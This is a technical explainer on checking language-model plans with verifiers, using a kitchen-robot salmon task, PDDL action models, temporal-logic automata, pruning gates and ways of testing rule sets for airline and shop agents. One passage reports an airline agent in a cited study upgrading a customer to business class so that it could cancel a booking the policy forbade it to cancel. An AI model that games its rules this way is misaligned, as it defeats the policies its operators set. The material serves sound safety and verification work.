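# Pruning Infeasible Actions and Repairing Language-Model Plans with Verifier Feedback

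## Plans, actions and the checks applied to them

A language-model planner uses a large language model to read a task described in ordinary words and write out the actions that a robot or software agent should take to complete it. This sequence of actions, which may contain branches, is called a plan. Researchers have tried the approach on simulated household robots, desktop robot arms and customer-service agents that call software tools. The model only writes text, so a separate controller turns each step into a movement or a call to a program.

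Some steps in a plan may be impossible to carry out, and others may be possible but dangerous. Designers therefore place a verifier between the model and the controller. A verifier is a component outside the planning model that accepts or rejects an action or a whole plan by checking it against a specification, which states the rules, the action model and the goal in a form a program can check. After a rejection, the verifier can return a diagnostic, such as the failing step and the broken rule, and the model can then produce a repair, a revised version of all or part of the plan.

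Programs were used to check plans before language models existed. Classical planners search through an explicit description of every available action, and validators such as VAL, which dates from 2004, replay a finished plan against that description. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), who train small planning models for robots in *SLoSa*, note that classical planners need rigid symbolic input that somebody has to engineer, and that search time can increase steeply with more objects and steps. Language models take loose instructions and answer directly, but there is no guarantee that their plans are correct. Adding a verifier can recover part of that guarantee.

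### How a language model produces a plan

Some systems prompt the language model for one action at a time. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), the prompt lists the actions available to the robot, the actions it has taken so far and what has changed around it. The model scores every candidate action, and the system uses those scores to choose the next one. Other systems prompt the model for the complete sequence before the robot acts. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) falls between the two. It prompts the model for a full plan, then for a new full plan from the current state whenever the robot has executed a set number of steps or a step has failed.

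Whether a model picks one action at a time or writes a complete plan determines what a verifier can check. A model that picks one action at a time can respond to what has actually happened, but the verifier can't check later actions because the model hasn't chosen them yet. With a complete plan, the verifier can check the whole sequence while every step can still be changed, though the plan relies on a prediction of how the world will respond.

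A language model's plan can read well and still be wrong about the world. The model continues text in ways its training made likely, and nothing in that process forces each step to match the actual state of the world, such as which doors are open. Written instructions also leave out steps that people find obvious. *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (2024) has an example of this in a prompt that shows the model what good plans look like. For the instruction "refrigerate the salmon", the sample plan finds the salmon, puts it in the fridge and closes the fridge, but never opens it. A person would open the fridge without being told, but a controller that follows the steps literally would try to put the salmon into a closed fridge.

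How often current models make such mistakes depends heavily on the test conditions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks in formal notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best classical planner solved 234, while GPT-3.5, an older model, had solved none. On 200 test problems with added safety constraints, Xu and colleagues found success rates of only 26.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, and most of the failures were steps whose preconditions did not hold. The models in that test had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which probably explains much of the gap, although the tasks and models also differed. Even the stronger result does not guarantee that the next plan will be valid. Corrêa and colleagues ran every model-written plan through VAL and discarded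 those that failed.

### States, actions and goals

Suppose a robot is standing at a kitchen counter beside a lit stove. There is salmon on the counter, and the robot must put it in the fridge, which is closed.

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. In the initial state of the salmon task, the robot is at the counter, its gripper is empty, the stove is on and the fridge is closed. The goal is a condition on the state at the end of the plan, in this case that the salmon is in the fridge. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it changes. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a household planner with a built-in verifier, uses only five kinds of fact to cover its vocabulary of household verbs: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. One of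 its rules is that PutIn requires an open container. The salmon task needs an action model of about the same size.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| TurnOff stove | robot at counter, stove on | stove off |
| Pick salmon | robot at counter, salmon on counter, gripper empty | robot holds salmon |
| MoveTo fridge | none | robot at fridge, no longer at counter |
| Open fridge | robot at fridge, fridge closed | fridge open |
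| PutIn | robot at fridge, robot holds salmon, fridge open | salmon in fridge, gripper empty |
| Close fridge | robot at fridge, fridge open | fridge closed |

Another word, Done, ends the plan and changes nothing. A program can apply the actions in order, starting from the initial state s₀. If the first action's preconditions hold in s₀, its effects produce s₁. The program then checks the second action's preconditions in s₁, and so on. A plan of n actions therefore yields a trace of n + 1 states, and nearly every check described below is applied to that trace.

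The table reflects design choices. For instance, it allows the robot to open the fridge while holding the salmon in its gripper. A one-armed robot might need an empty gripper to do this, so it would have to open the fridge before picking up the fish. Xu and colleagues impose that order in a similar task in the household simulator VirtualHome, but as a safety constraint rather than a precondition.

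### Infeasible, unsafe, or safe and useless

An infeasible action is one the robot cannot carry out because its preconditions do not hold. For example, PutIn is infeasible while the fridge is closed. An unsafe action is one the robot can carry out but which breaks a stated safety rule. If the household forbids an open fridge while the stove is lit, then Open is unsafe when the robot is at the fridge and the stove is on, even though the robot could open the door. A plan can also fail without containing either kind of action. For example, a plan consisting only of Done breaks no rule but leaves the salmon on the counter.

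An infeasible action usually causes a detectable failure, such as a simulator error or a gripper hitting a door, but an unsafe action can run without error. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can complete the task by placing the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer, but only the first plan leaves the knife within the child's reach.

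They tested 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks of this kind. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on 0.4% of tasks and produced a dangerous one on about 28%. Among the 18 open-weight models, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they would have worked, stayed between 38% and 57%. Being good at writing executable plans evidently does not make a model safe. But the models were given only facts such as "a child is near the table" and not the danger rules, so the figures measure how well models infer hazards. A model that has the rules in its prompt may do better.

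Published categories do not always match these definitions, which makes rates hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues count a plan that misses its goal as infeasible. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks plans while a model is still reasoning, uses the label "unsafe" for both failed preconditions and broken safety rules. The *SLoSa* verifier separates the outcomes but tests them in a fixed order (format, preconditions, safety, goal) and records only the first failure. Under that scheme, GPT-5.6 Sol's safety violation rate is only 0.5%, but 73% of its plans failed on a precondition and were never tested for safety.

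### Writing the action model in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, is the standard notation for actions, preconditions, effects and goals. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the possible facts about them and the available actions; the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In the domain file, PutIn looks like this:

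```
(:action put-in
  :parameters   (?item ?box)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?box) (holding ?item) (open ?box))
  :effect       (and (in ?item ?box) (not (holding ?item))))
```

The words with question marks are slots. Filling them with `salmon` and `fridge` gives the concrete action in the table above. The goal in the task file is `(in salmon fridge)`.

An ordinary PDDL goal describes the final state and does not constrain anything it leaves out. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) illustrates this with a beer-fetching task. Two classical planners, Fast Downward and ENHSP, reliably took a beer from a fridge, opened it and set it on the table, but they left the fridge door open because closing it would have added a step that the goal did not require. A language model added the step unprompted, presumably because it had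 learned to do so from human text. A verifier can enforce closing the door only if that requirement is stated explicitly.

### Rules about time: LTL and automata

Linear temporal logic, LTL, is a formal language for rules about order and time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and two of them are enough here. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The kitchen has two rules:

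- Rule 1: `G not(fridge_open and stove_on)`. The fridge is never open while the stove is on.
- Rule 2: `G(fridge_open implies F not fridge_open)`. Whenever the fridge is open, it is closed at some later point.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing household agents, sorts its safety rules into these same two types. State invariants forbid a situation, as in "the oven is never on with kitchen paper nearby". Ordering constraints require one thing to follow another, as in "if the oven is on, it is eventually turned off". Software agents need the same types of rules. For example, `G(not authenticated implies not access)` forbids an agent to read data whenever it has not logged in.

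Pnueli's LTL describes behaviour that runs forever, but a plan stops. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi worked out a version for finite sequences in 2013, usually written LTLf, and it is the natural reading for plans. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives the definitions position by position. For a trace s₀, …, sₙ and any position i:

- `G p` holds at i if p holds at every position from i to n.
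- `F p` holds at i if p holds at some position from i to n.

A plan satisfies a rule if the rule holds at position 0. Removing the upper limit n from these definitions gives the ones for infinite traces.

On a finite plan, rule 2 means that the fridge is closed at the end. If the fridge is open in the last state, `F not fridge_open` fails there because there is no later state in which the door could be closed. If the fridge is closed in the last state, every earlier opening has a closed state after it, so the rule holds. On an endless trace, rule 2 would require only that the fridge be closed infinitely often, and no finite stretch of behaviour could break it, because the robot might still close the door later.

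To check such rules, a program converts each one into an automaton, a state machine that reads the trace one state at a time. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which an automaton has a set of automaton states, one of them the starting state; a transition function that picks the next automaton state from the current one and the facts now true; and a subset of accepting states. Every LTLf rule has an automaton that finishes in an accepting state on exactly the traces that satisfy the rule.

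Both kitchen automata need only two states. The automaton for rule 1 starts in the accepting state "intact" and moves to "broken" as soon as the fridge is open with the stove on. It never leaves "broken", so a verifier can report a breach of rule 1 as soon as it happens. The automaton for rule 2 starts in the accepting state "settled", moves to "pending" when the fridge opens, and returns to "settled" when it closes. Later steps can still close the fridge, so a plan violates rule 2 only if it ends in "pending".

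### Four drafts of one plan

Suppose the model's first answer resembles the sample plan with the missing step: pick up the salmon, go to the fridge, put the salmon in. The verifier rejects this plan, and the model revises it.

| Draft | Steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick salmon, MoveTo fridge, PutIn, Done | PutIn is infeasible: the fridge is closed |
| 2 | Pick salmon, MoveTo fridge, Open, PutIn, Done | Open is unsafe: it breaks rule 1 |
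| 3 | TurnOff stove, Pick salmon, MoveTo fridge, Open, PutIn, Done | breaks rule 2: the fridge is still open at the end |
| 4 | TurnOff stove, Pick salmon, MoveTo fridge, Open, PutIn, Close, Done | valid |

Adding the missing Open to draft 1 makes every step feasible but creates a hazard. The position of a correction also matters. If the model had inserted TurnOff just before Open, the new step would have been infeasible, because by then the robot is at the fridge and the stove is at the counter.

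Draft 2 breaks rule 1 and also leaves the fridge open. A verifier that stops at the first violation, like the one in *SAGE*, reports the breach of rule 1 first and the open fridge only in the next round. Draft 3 reaches the goal and each of its steps is correct on its own, but it omits a necessary step.

The trace of draft 4 shows the two automata at work.

| After | fridge_open | stove_on | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
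|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | no | yes | intact | settled |
| TurnOff stove | no | no | intact | settled |
| Pick salmon | no | no | intact | settled |
| MoveTo fridge | no | no | intact | settled |
| Open fridge | yes | no | intact | pending |
| PutIn | yes | no | intact | pending |
| Close fridge | no | no | intact | settled |

### The order of work, and when a check can run

Building such a system starts with writing the rules and the action model. Pruning then removes infeasible and unsafe actions from the agent's choices before they run, often with the help of the automata just described. Next, whole-plan verification uses a plan validator or a model checker to test every step and branch before the first action. If the plan fails, the verifier reports why and may supply a counterexample, a concrete state or run that shows how the plan breaks a rule. The language model then repairs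 the plan, and the cycle repeats until a plan passes or the system gives up. The final step is measurement, which has to count finished tasks as well as broken rules, because a robot that only ever answers Done would never break a rule, even though it does no work.

Later stages inherit the errors of earlier ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a similar chain of specification, verification and enforcement and regards every stage as fragile. Xu and colleagues note that a "valid" verdict from their *SafeInferCom* verifier is relative to the supplied specification and does not cover facts missing from the model, faulty perception or a slip of the gripper. If nobody writes rule 1, the only fault the checks can find in draft 2 is the open door.

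A check can run at four points, the earliest of which is while the model is still reasoning. *SafeInferCom* pauses a reasoning model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", prompts it to write out the plan its reasoning implies so far, and sends that plan to the verifier. Models sometimes find a correct plan and then abandon it. In one elevator-scheduling domain, 84.4% of a 32-billion-parameter model's failed answers came after a valid plan had appeared in its reasoning.

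A check between generation and execution covers the finished plan and can reject any of the first three drafts before the robot leaves the counter. A check before each action uses the real state at that point, including changes the plan did not foresee. But it looks only a short way ahead, so it blocks PutIn in draft 1 only after the robot has carried the fish across the kitchen. In draft 3, it finds nothing to block until the robot reaches Done, and it blocks Done only if it treats Done as an action that must wait while rule 2 is pending. A check after execution uses the log of what happened. It can support audits and supply training data, but it cannot prevent the harm it finds. Of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards; the other nine have no defined time for the check.

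Robots that handle objects have control and execution layers below the plan, so a valid plan can still lead to an unsafe movement. Draft 4, for example, doesn't specify how hard the robot should pull the fridge door. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety measures that act on the plan, those that shape the movements a control policy proposes, and those that monitor the physical execution.

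## Writing the rules a verifier will enforce

Most safety rules start as ordinary text. A household tells its robot to keep the fridge closed, an airline writes a cancellation policy, and a programmer describes a software tool in a code comment. Before a verifier can enforce any of these, a designer has to pick a kind of rule that can express the requirement, translate the text into it, and check that the translation means the same thing.

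### What each kind of rule can express

Preconditions and effects are the easiest rules to write, because the designer can list the facts that each of the robot's actions needs and changes. In *SAGE*, for example, Bui and colleagues let the robot pick something up only if it has found an object and its gripper is empty. A precondition refers only to the current state. It can depend on the past only if the designer adds a fact that records the past, such as "the gripper has touched raw fish", and it can't require the robot to do something later.

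Temporal rules can refer to both the past and the future, but ordinary LTL builds them from facts that are either true or false, so it handles identities and amounts badly. "Cancel only a reservation you have looked up" would need separate facts for every reservation in the database. The available operators also limit which rules can be written. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin) describes a planner for farm robots that uses co-safe LTL, a restricted form in which a finite part of a run is always enough to prove that a true formula holds. It has "eventually", so a farmer can demand a temperature reading, but it has no "always", so it can't express kitchen rule 1, which has to hold in every state.

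Software agents pass names, amounts and dates to their tools, so the rules for these agents have to refer to data. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that plans and monitors tool calls, uses two kinds of rule. One is a tool contract, which states what a single call requires and what it returns. The contract for a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number in return. The verifier relies on that guarantee when it checks later steps, so SOTERIA aborts the run if a tool's result breaks its contract. Because a contract covers only one call, it can reject a refund of minus $50 but can't check whether the agent looked up the booking first.

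Policy rules cover the whole log of calls, in which each entry records the tool, its inputs and its result. They can compare one entry with another:

```
for every call c to Cancel-Reservation
there is an earlier call d to No-Flown
with d.reservation = c.reservation and d.result = true
```

In words, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that same reservation and finding that none of its flights has already flown.

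A policy rule can also state where a value must come from. In *SOTERIA*'s example, a refund amount must derive from a lookup of the reservation. For each variable in a plan, the verifier lists the tools whose results went into it. A variable computed from two others inherits both lists, and a variable set to a fixed number gets an empty one. If the refund amount's list doesn't include the lookup tool, the plan fails the check.

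This data-origin rule catches an amount the model made up, but it doesn't check arithmetic, so it would accept twice the fare, which still derives from the fare. When the exact value matters, the rule should compare it directly with a field in the lookup result. In the airline rules that He and colleagues actually enforce, the data requirements are comparisons of this kind.

### Translating a sentence step by step

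A language model can write the first version of a formula. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a module that enforces LTL rules on household robots, and they adapted Lang2LTL, a framework that splits the translation into small steps. One of their rules is "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." With the kitchen's vocabulary, the steps would go as follows:

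1. **Extraction.** The model picks out the phrases that refer to something in the world. "Close the fridge" becomes A and "opened it" becomes B.
2. **Grounding.** The model matches each phrase to a fact in a fixed vocabulary. A is `not fridge_open` and B is `fridge_open`.
3. **Translation.** The model translates the sentence with the placeholders still in it, "You must A if you have ever B", into `G(B implies F A)`.
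4. **Substitution.** Putting the facts back gives `G(fridge_open implies F not fridge_open)`, which is kitchen rule 2.

The placeholders reduce the number of patterns the model has to handle, because the same formula works for fridges, ovens and front doors. Yang and colleagues also translate each constraint separately and join the results with "and", so the model never has to write one long formula. They put worked examples in the prompt and don't train the model further.

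A person who can read LTL then compares each formula with its sentence. Yang and colleagues include this review because they want a method that could in principle meet industrial standards such as ISO 61508. They cite evidence that even experts find checking a formula easier than writing one. The review is essential because a formula can pass every automatic check on its form and still mean the wrong thing.

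### A fridge rule translated backwards

Suppose the model follows the word order of the sentence in step 3 and writes `G(A implies F B)`. After substitution, the rule is `G(not fridge_open implies F fridge_open)`, which means that whenever the fridge is closed, it is open at some later point. The formula parses and uses only facts from the vocabulary. The last two drafts of the salmon plan show the effect of this rule.

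| Plan | Fridge at the end | Intended rule | Backwards rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 3, without Close | open | rejects | accepts |
| Draft 4, with Close | closed | accepts | rejects |

Draft 3 passes the backwards rule because every state with a closed fridge has a later state with an open one. The verifier therefore accepts a plan in which the robot leaves the door open and the salmon spoils. Draft 4 fails because it ends with the fridge closed, so there is no later state in which the fridge is open.

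Repair would make things worse, because the diagnostic for draft 4 would point to the closed fridge and the model would probably delete the Close step, turning the good plan into the bad one.

### How often translations mean the right thing

A formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning, so studies of translation have to measure form and meaning separately. For LTL, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended meaning. They give no overall figure for correct meaning, and they found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

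Their review reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are semantically correct. These figures are the scores of two models in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any examples in its prompt, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, scored 34.2% after training on the task.

In that test, a model received a PDDL domain file and an English description of a task, and had to write the matching task file. Many different files can describe the same task, so Zuo and colleagues couldn't just compare text. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any goal facts left implicit, and tests whether the two graphs match. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but roughly 70% of all its files described a solvable task other than the one in the text.

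These scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would write safety rules. The models date from 2024, and the tasks were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The models had to describe only the starting state and the goal, because the test supplied the action model and had no safety rules. Many of the errors also came from the models repeatedly adding object types to domains that had none, and accuracy rose sharply when the scoring ignored types.

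Newer models do much better on narrow versions of the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo and Chrpa (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. That accuracy is good for a single goal but less so for a set of rules. If each rule independently had a 96% chance of being right, a set of 24 rules would be error-free only about 38% of the time.

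In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system that uses GPT-5.4 to write PDDL solved every task in three of four sets from the planning benchmark PlanBench, and more than 90% in the fourth. However, these scores measure how often the plans succeed, and a slightly wrong PDDL file can still lead to a successful plan.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) examined that gap in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Their system accepts a task file only if it parses, fits the domain, has a solution that the validator VAL confirms, and passes a second model call that compares the file with the original text. They then compared the generated files with reference files. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as in the main runs with the older GPT-4.1-mini, the system often accepted most files, but agreement with the references varied more and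 was weakest in tasks involving time and numbers. Some mismatches may be harmless, because for many domains the comparison is structural and would count an equivalent goal as wrong if it were written differently.

Models small enough to run on a robot are much less reliable. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Before extra training, 70% to 85% of their task files parsed, but only 10% to 38% of those had a solution. A typical faulty file named the package, the truck and both locations but left out the road between them. Training on examples raised the solvable share from 9.7% to 80.1% for Llama 3.1-8B but lowered it from 37.5% to 29.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

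A missing road is easy to notice because the planner finds no plan, but a missing safety rule causes no failure because the verifier simply accepts more plans. None of these tests measures how often a language model leaves out a safety rule, and most don't ask it to write an action model. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does. The language model gets a general description of the task and the names of the actions, and has to work out the preconditions and effects. This is closer to the work of a designer who starts from a list of tools.

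### What a rule set costs to write

He and colleagues wrote rules for three sets of tasks: 24 formulas for an airline's customer service, 33 for an online shop, and 41 for general office and programming work. A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents and tool descriptions, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand and added missing rules. Each set took a few hours, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. When the researchers later audited their results, they found that some rules were wrongly encoded and others were still missing, and they corrected the sets.

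Action models for household robots take less work to produce. The *SAGE* verifier is about 250 lines of hand-written Python, and Bui and colleagues show that a program can recover most of its rules from logged interaction. Each log entry records the state, the action the robot tried and whether it worked. For each action, the program infers the combination of facts that must hold for it to succeed. It recovered 14 of 16 rules in the simulator they were written for, and 13 of 16 in computer-generated houses it had not seen. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game with different actions, the inferred rules scored 0.89 on held-out data.

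The logs record only whether an action succeeded, so this method can't learn whether it was safe. If a robot opens the fridge beside a lit stove, the log records a success, and the program treats the action as allowed. To learn rule 1 from logs, someone would first have to label the dangerous entries, which means deciding what the rule is. Rule induction can therefore replace much of the manual work of writing preconditions, but people still have to supply the safety rules.

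### Testing a rule set before relying on it

**Coverage.** He and colleagues check that each policy clause about changing data maps to at least one formula, provided that the log of tool calls contains enough information to enforce it. This catches clauses that have no formula, but not requirements that nobody wrote into the policy. Requirements that apply to every task therefore need their own list. For example, a vegetable farmer working with Zuzuárregui and Carpin asked for 300 feet of seed in a single row, in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. Their system checked the robot's mission against a formula derived from the farmer's request, and no separate rule kept the robot inside the field.

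Coverage also doesn't show that a formula is strong enough. The airline policy in *SOTERIA* sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formula accepts either amount in both cases. Another rule requires the agent to have found a cancelled or delayed flight, but it doesn't connect that status to the amount. A family of four with a delayed flight could therefore receive $400 instead of $200 without breaking either rule. *SOTERIA* prints its formulas in shortened form, so the code itself may be stricter, but a reviewer who only checked that each clause was covered would have missed the problem.

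**Known good and bad traces.** For every rule, the designer should keep at least one trace the rule must accept and one it must reject. Pairs that differ by a single step are the most useful. Drafts 3 and 4 are such a pair, and checking them against the fridge rule would show that it is backwards.

One of the office rules in *SOTERIA* shows why both kinds of trace are necessary. The rule is meant to stop an agent from deleting important files through the terminal. As printed, it blocks any command that contains the letters "rm", the name of the usual delete command, together with an extension such as ".csv". It therefore blocks the harmless command `python format.py sales.csv`, because "format" contains "rm", but allows `find . -name "*.csv" -delete`, which deletes every .csv file in the folder.

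Logs of real failures make good test cases, particularly after some editing. In one airline run without guardrails, the agent upgraded a customer to business class because the policy allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, and then cancelled the booking. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their rules reject the log because the agent never checked whether any flights had already flown and didn't look up the booking after the upgrade, so no lookup showed a business-class ticket. If a tester adds the flown check and a lookup after the upgrade, none of the 24 printed formulas stops the cancellation. The edited log shows that a rule is missing, which a tester could overlook with the original log because the rules already reject it for the missing checks.

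A program can also generate sample runs from the formula itself. Zuzuárregui and Carpin use a tool called Spot to produce runs that the formula accepts, then ask a person or a second language model whether they match the request. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the formulas and GPT-5, from a different company, judged the runs. One request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and Claude corrected it. Many of the other retries were due to mismatched brackets, and error messages were enough to fix all of those.

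The full system got 11 of 14 missions right in all five attempts. It got its two worst missions, both loosely worded, right in two of five attempts. Reading sample runs requires no knowledge of LTL, so it is a good way for the people who know the work best to review a formula. But accepted runs don't show which good plans a formula blocks, so the reviewer should see some rejected runs too.

**Contradictions.** Two rules can each be sensible and still be impossible to satisfy together. A program can test for this by combining the automata of all the rules into one and searching for a path to an accepting state. If there is none, no plan can pass. This search misses conflicts between the rules and the robot's tasks, because doing nothing satisfies many sets of rules. Suppose the household adds a third rule, `G stove_on`, because soup has to simmer all afternoon. The robot can obey all three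 rules by leaving the fridge shut, so the search finds no contradiction. But the salmon task is now impossible, because PutIn needs an open fridge and rule 1 forbids an open fridge while the stove is on. The search therefore has to include the action model and the goal of each ordinary task, which a classical planner can handle for small domains.

**Rules that can never be triggered.** The opposite fault is a rule that never rejects anything, which a single misspelling can cause. If a formula refers to `refrigerator_open` but the actions change only `fridge_open`, the formula's condition never becomes true, so every plan satisfies the rule. Checking that all names exist in the domain, as Rosa and colleagues do for task files, finds this kind of error.

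Other cases require searching for a feasible plan that breaks the rule but obeys all the others. If no such plan exists, the rule is redundant, which is sometimes harmless. For example, one airline rule requires a reservation number to match an earlier lookup before the agent cancels, but the rule about flown flights already includes that requirement.

Four of the shop's rules are more worrying. According to their description, the payment method for a return, an exchange or a changed order must come from the customer's profile or from the order itself. As printed, the second option requires only that the agent has looked up the order, whatever the payment method. Other rules already require that lookup before each of these actions, so an agent that obeys them could send a refund to any card and the four payment rules would never block it.

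## Removing infeasible and unsafe actions before they run

Once the rules are in a form a program can check, the system can use them to prune actions. A pruner can check each action after the model writes it, or change the probabilities the model uses to pick its next words. Both methods need an accurate record of the current state, and most pruners check only one action at a time.

### A gate for preconditions

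The gate in *SAGE* replays the agent's steps against the action model and stops at the first one that can't run:

```
state = initial state
for each step in the plan:
    if the step's preconditions fail in state:
        return the step and the reason
    state = state after the step's effects
return "valid"
```

Bui and colleagues list two other common rules besides those for Pick and PutIn described earlier. Place requires the robot to be holding something and to have arrived at the place named in the action. Open, Close, TurnOn and TurnOff require the robot to have found the object named in the action.

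The gate never calls a language model. On a small computer of the kind that robots carry, it took 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

Bui and colleagues tested the gate on 38 simulated household tasks, with four models and several planning methods. The gate blocked 206 actions. They also measured step success, the share of a plan's steps that the simulator accepts, with and without the gate.

| Planning method | Change in step success | Statistically significant? |
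|---|---|---|
| Direct (one prompt, no checks) | +0.107 | yes |
| Chain of thought (reasons before planning) | +0.081 | no |
| Hierarchical (splits the task into sub-goals) | +0.041 | no |
| SAGE (already checks its own plans) | +0.016 | no |

The gate has no access to the simulator's verdicts, so they are an independent check on its decisions. However, each blocked action also triggered a repair, so the gains come from blocking and repair combined. They are largest for the planner that produces the most infeasible steps.

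Results from a separate VirtualHome benchmark, which has its own scoring program, fit this pattern. The verifier raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 percentage points for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. It did not change how often plans reached their goals.

Bui and colleagues call the 206 blocked actions "unsafe", but the gate checks only preconditions, so they were infeasible under this report's definitions. The gate would still allow an unsafe action whose preconditions are met, such as opening a fridge beside a lit stove.

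### An automaton for temporal rules

Safety Chip, the module by Yang and colleagues, converts its combined LTL rules into one automaton and checks each proposed action as follows:

1. Predict which facts will hold during and after the action.
2. Advance the automaton with those facts.
3. Refuse the action if the automaton's new state has no path to an accepting state.
4. If the action is Done, refuse it unless the automaton is in an accepting state.

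Step 1 covers the time during an action because a robot can break a rule before the action ends, for example by crossing a forbidden room on its way to an allowed one. The method assumes these predictions are perfect. In their VirtualHome experiments, Yang and colleagues read object locations and states directly from the simulator, which a real robot can't do.

Suppose a kitchen robot has both a precondition gate and this monitor, and the model proposes one action at a time. The rule columns show the state each automaton would be in after the action.

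| Proposed action | State before the action | Gate | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick salmon | at counter, gripper empty, stove on, fridge closed | pass | intact | settled | run |
| MoveTo fridge | at counter, holding salmon, stove on, fridge closed | pass | intact | settled | run |
| PutIn | at fridge, holding salmon, stove on, fridge closed | fail | – | – | block |
| Open fridge | same | pass | broken | pending | block |
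| Done | same | pass | intact | settled | run |

The gate blocks PutIn because the fridge is closed. Open passes the gate, but the monitor blocks it because it would permanently break rule 1. While rule 2 is "pending", the monitor blocks only Done, so in draft 3 it would keep the robot at the fridge until the robot closed the door.

In the table, Done is allowed because both rules are satisfied, and the robot stops in front of a closed fridge with the salmon in its gripper.

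### Dead ends and lookahead

The mistake in that run was MoveTo fridge, which passed every check. The robot can turn the stove off only at the counter, and the action model has no action that takes the robot back there. Once it leaves the counter, it can't open the fridge without breaking rule 1.

The rules can also become impossible to satisfy. Suppose the household adds that salmon, once picked up, must end up in the fridge: `G(holding_salmon implies F salmon_in_fridge)`. After MoveTo fridge, the automaton still has a path to an accepting state, because a later state with the salmon in the fridge would satisfy the new rule. But the automaton doesn't model how salmon gets into a fridge. PutIn is infeasible, the monitor blocks Open and now also Done, and the robot can only repeat MoveTo forever.

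Avoiding such dead ends requires a search through the rules and the action model together. Each state in this search combines the facts about the kitchen with the current states of the automata. The program works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the goal holds and all the rules are satisfied.
2. Mark every state from which some feasible, permitted action leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

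The pruner then allows only actions that lead to marked states. With the original two rules, the robot can reach 12 states without breaking rule 1, and the search marks eight of them. In the other four, the robot is at the fridge with the stove still on or the salmon left behind. So while the stove is on, lookahead removes MoveTo fridge from the choices at the counter. It leaves TurnOff stove and, if the gripper is empty, Pick salmon.

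The computation needed for lookahead grows quickly, since 30 yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a billion states. Lookahead also depends more on the action model than a one-step gate does. A real robot could probably walk back to the counter, in which case lookahead would block a move that leads only to a short detour.

### Changing the model's choices

An early way of steering a model away from infeasible actions was to score them. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), which introduced the robot planner SayCan, the robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description. For every skill, the system multiplies two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product:

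score = P(description | instruction) × P(success | current state)

The language model supplies the first number, which measures how well the skill fits the instruction. A value function trained on the robot's experience supplies the second.

Suppose the robot is holding the salmon in front of the closed fridge. In this made-up example, the language model gives PutIn a probability of 0.7 and Open 0.2, and their estimated chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives PutIn a score of 0.035 and Open a score of 0.18, so the robot opens the fridge. Whether the stove is on doesn't affect the score, because the fridge door opens just as easily either way. The score only ranks the skills, so the robot still tries one even if all of them are likely to fail.

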